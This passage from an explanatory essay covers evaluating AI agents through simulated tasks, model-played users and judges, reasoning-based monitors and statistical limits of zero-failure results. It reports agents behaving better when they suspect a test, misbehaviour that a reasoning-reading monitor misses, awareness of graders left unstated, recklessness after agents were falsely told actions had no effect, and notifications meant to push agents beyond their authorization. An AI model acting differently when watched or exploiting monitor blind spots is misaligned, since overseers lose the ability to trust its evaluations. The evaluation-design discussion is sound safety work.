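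To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed Sol the original and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the replays were realistic but still distinguishable from real work.

The method would be harder to apply to a browser agent. A coding workspace consists mostly of files that a developer can restore, while a simulated airline would need made-up refund rules, error pages and employee replies. The developer would also need records of what real users did in their accounts, which means keeping copies of their mail and bank pages. Because the simulation replays only one turn, it can't show what the agent would do after the user answered a question.

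### When models play the users and the judges

In many of these tests, a language model plays the user. This simulated user answers promptly, remembers the original request and rarely approves something while distracted. A simulated airline employee may also be unrealistic, for example by politely accepting every explanation. Developers can check this by having people play the same parts in a small sample of runs. If the agent asks more questions or makes more false statements with people than in the simulations, the simulated tests don't fully capture how it behaves with people.

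Judges also make mistakes. The automated judge in *OS-Harm* agreed fairly well with human reviewers, scoring 0.76 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare agents that fail often but not to count rare events. A judge that wrongly flagged one run in 2,000 as serious would produce about 27 false flags in OpenAI's 54,218 tasks, nearly as many as the 34 serious flags that Astra received. In each of two other OpenAI tests, a model flagged one run, and human reviewers found that both were false alarms. People can review 34 serious flags by hand, but finding what the judge missed is harder because someone has to read a sample of the runs it passed.

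The monitor in OpenAI's simulation relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed, though highly destructive actions would usually be visible without the reasoning. Maya's test avoids much of this problem because software can check the server's log to see which card received the refund. The developer can then use human and model judges only for questions such as whether a statement to the airline was misleading.

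### Does the agent know that it's a test?

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in someone's real account. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the models may have suspected a test in some of the remaining tasks without writing it down.

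Other tests found far more suspicion of being tested. The research group Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Opus 5 mentioned such suspicions less often than Anthropic's earlier models, but Anthropic found cases in the model's internal activity where it seemed aware of a grader without mentioning one.

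An agent that suspects it is being tested can also become more reckless if it concludes that its actions will have no real effects. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told this, and it was false. An agent should therefore act as though the accounts are real unless its user or developer has clearly established otherwise, and even then stay within the task.

Test designers can make the agent less likely to suspect a test by including ordinary clutter and not labelling the trap. They should also run plenty of tasks in which nothing goes wrong, since a mailbox where every third message is an attack looks like a test. They can also use these uneventful tasks to count how many needless questions the agent asks.

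### What a perfect score can show

OpenAI generated tasks to test whether misleading notifications could push its dots into acting on their own initiative. The notifications encouraged an unsupported conclusion or an inappropriate action. For Maya, a notification might suggest that she had already agreed to a voucher. The dots were supposed to check the evidence and stay within what the user had authorized, and they did so in all 151 tasks.

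No failures in 151 tasks doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is r, and each task is an independent draw, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − r)^151

An agent with a 1% failure rate would still have about a 22% chance of a perfect score. That chance falls to 5% at a failure rate just under 2%, so a perfect score rules out rates above about 2% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

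A 2% failure rate would be tolerable when an agent chooses a seat but alarming when it sends money. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence, OpenAI would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure. It would need almost 5,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one problem as rare as Astra's serious flags in the coding simulation.

A developer would learn more from a few hundred new cases, written by people who have seen agents fail in real accounts, than from rerunning the same 151 tasks. Reruns measure how consistently an agent handles those particular hints, but Maya's airline may send one that resembles none of them. The original result should also be read with caution, because OpenAI generated all the tasks with one automated process, and they may share features that make the hints easy to recognize.
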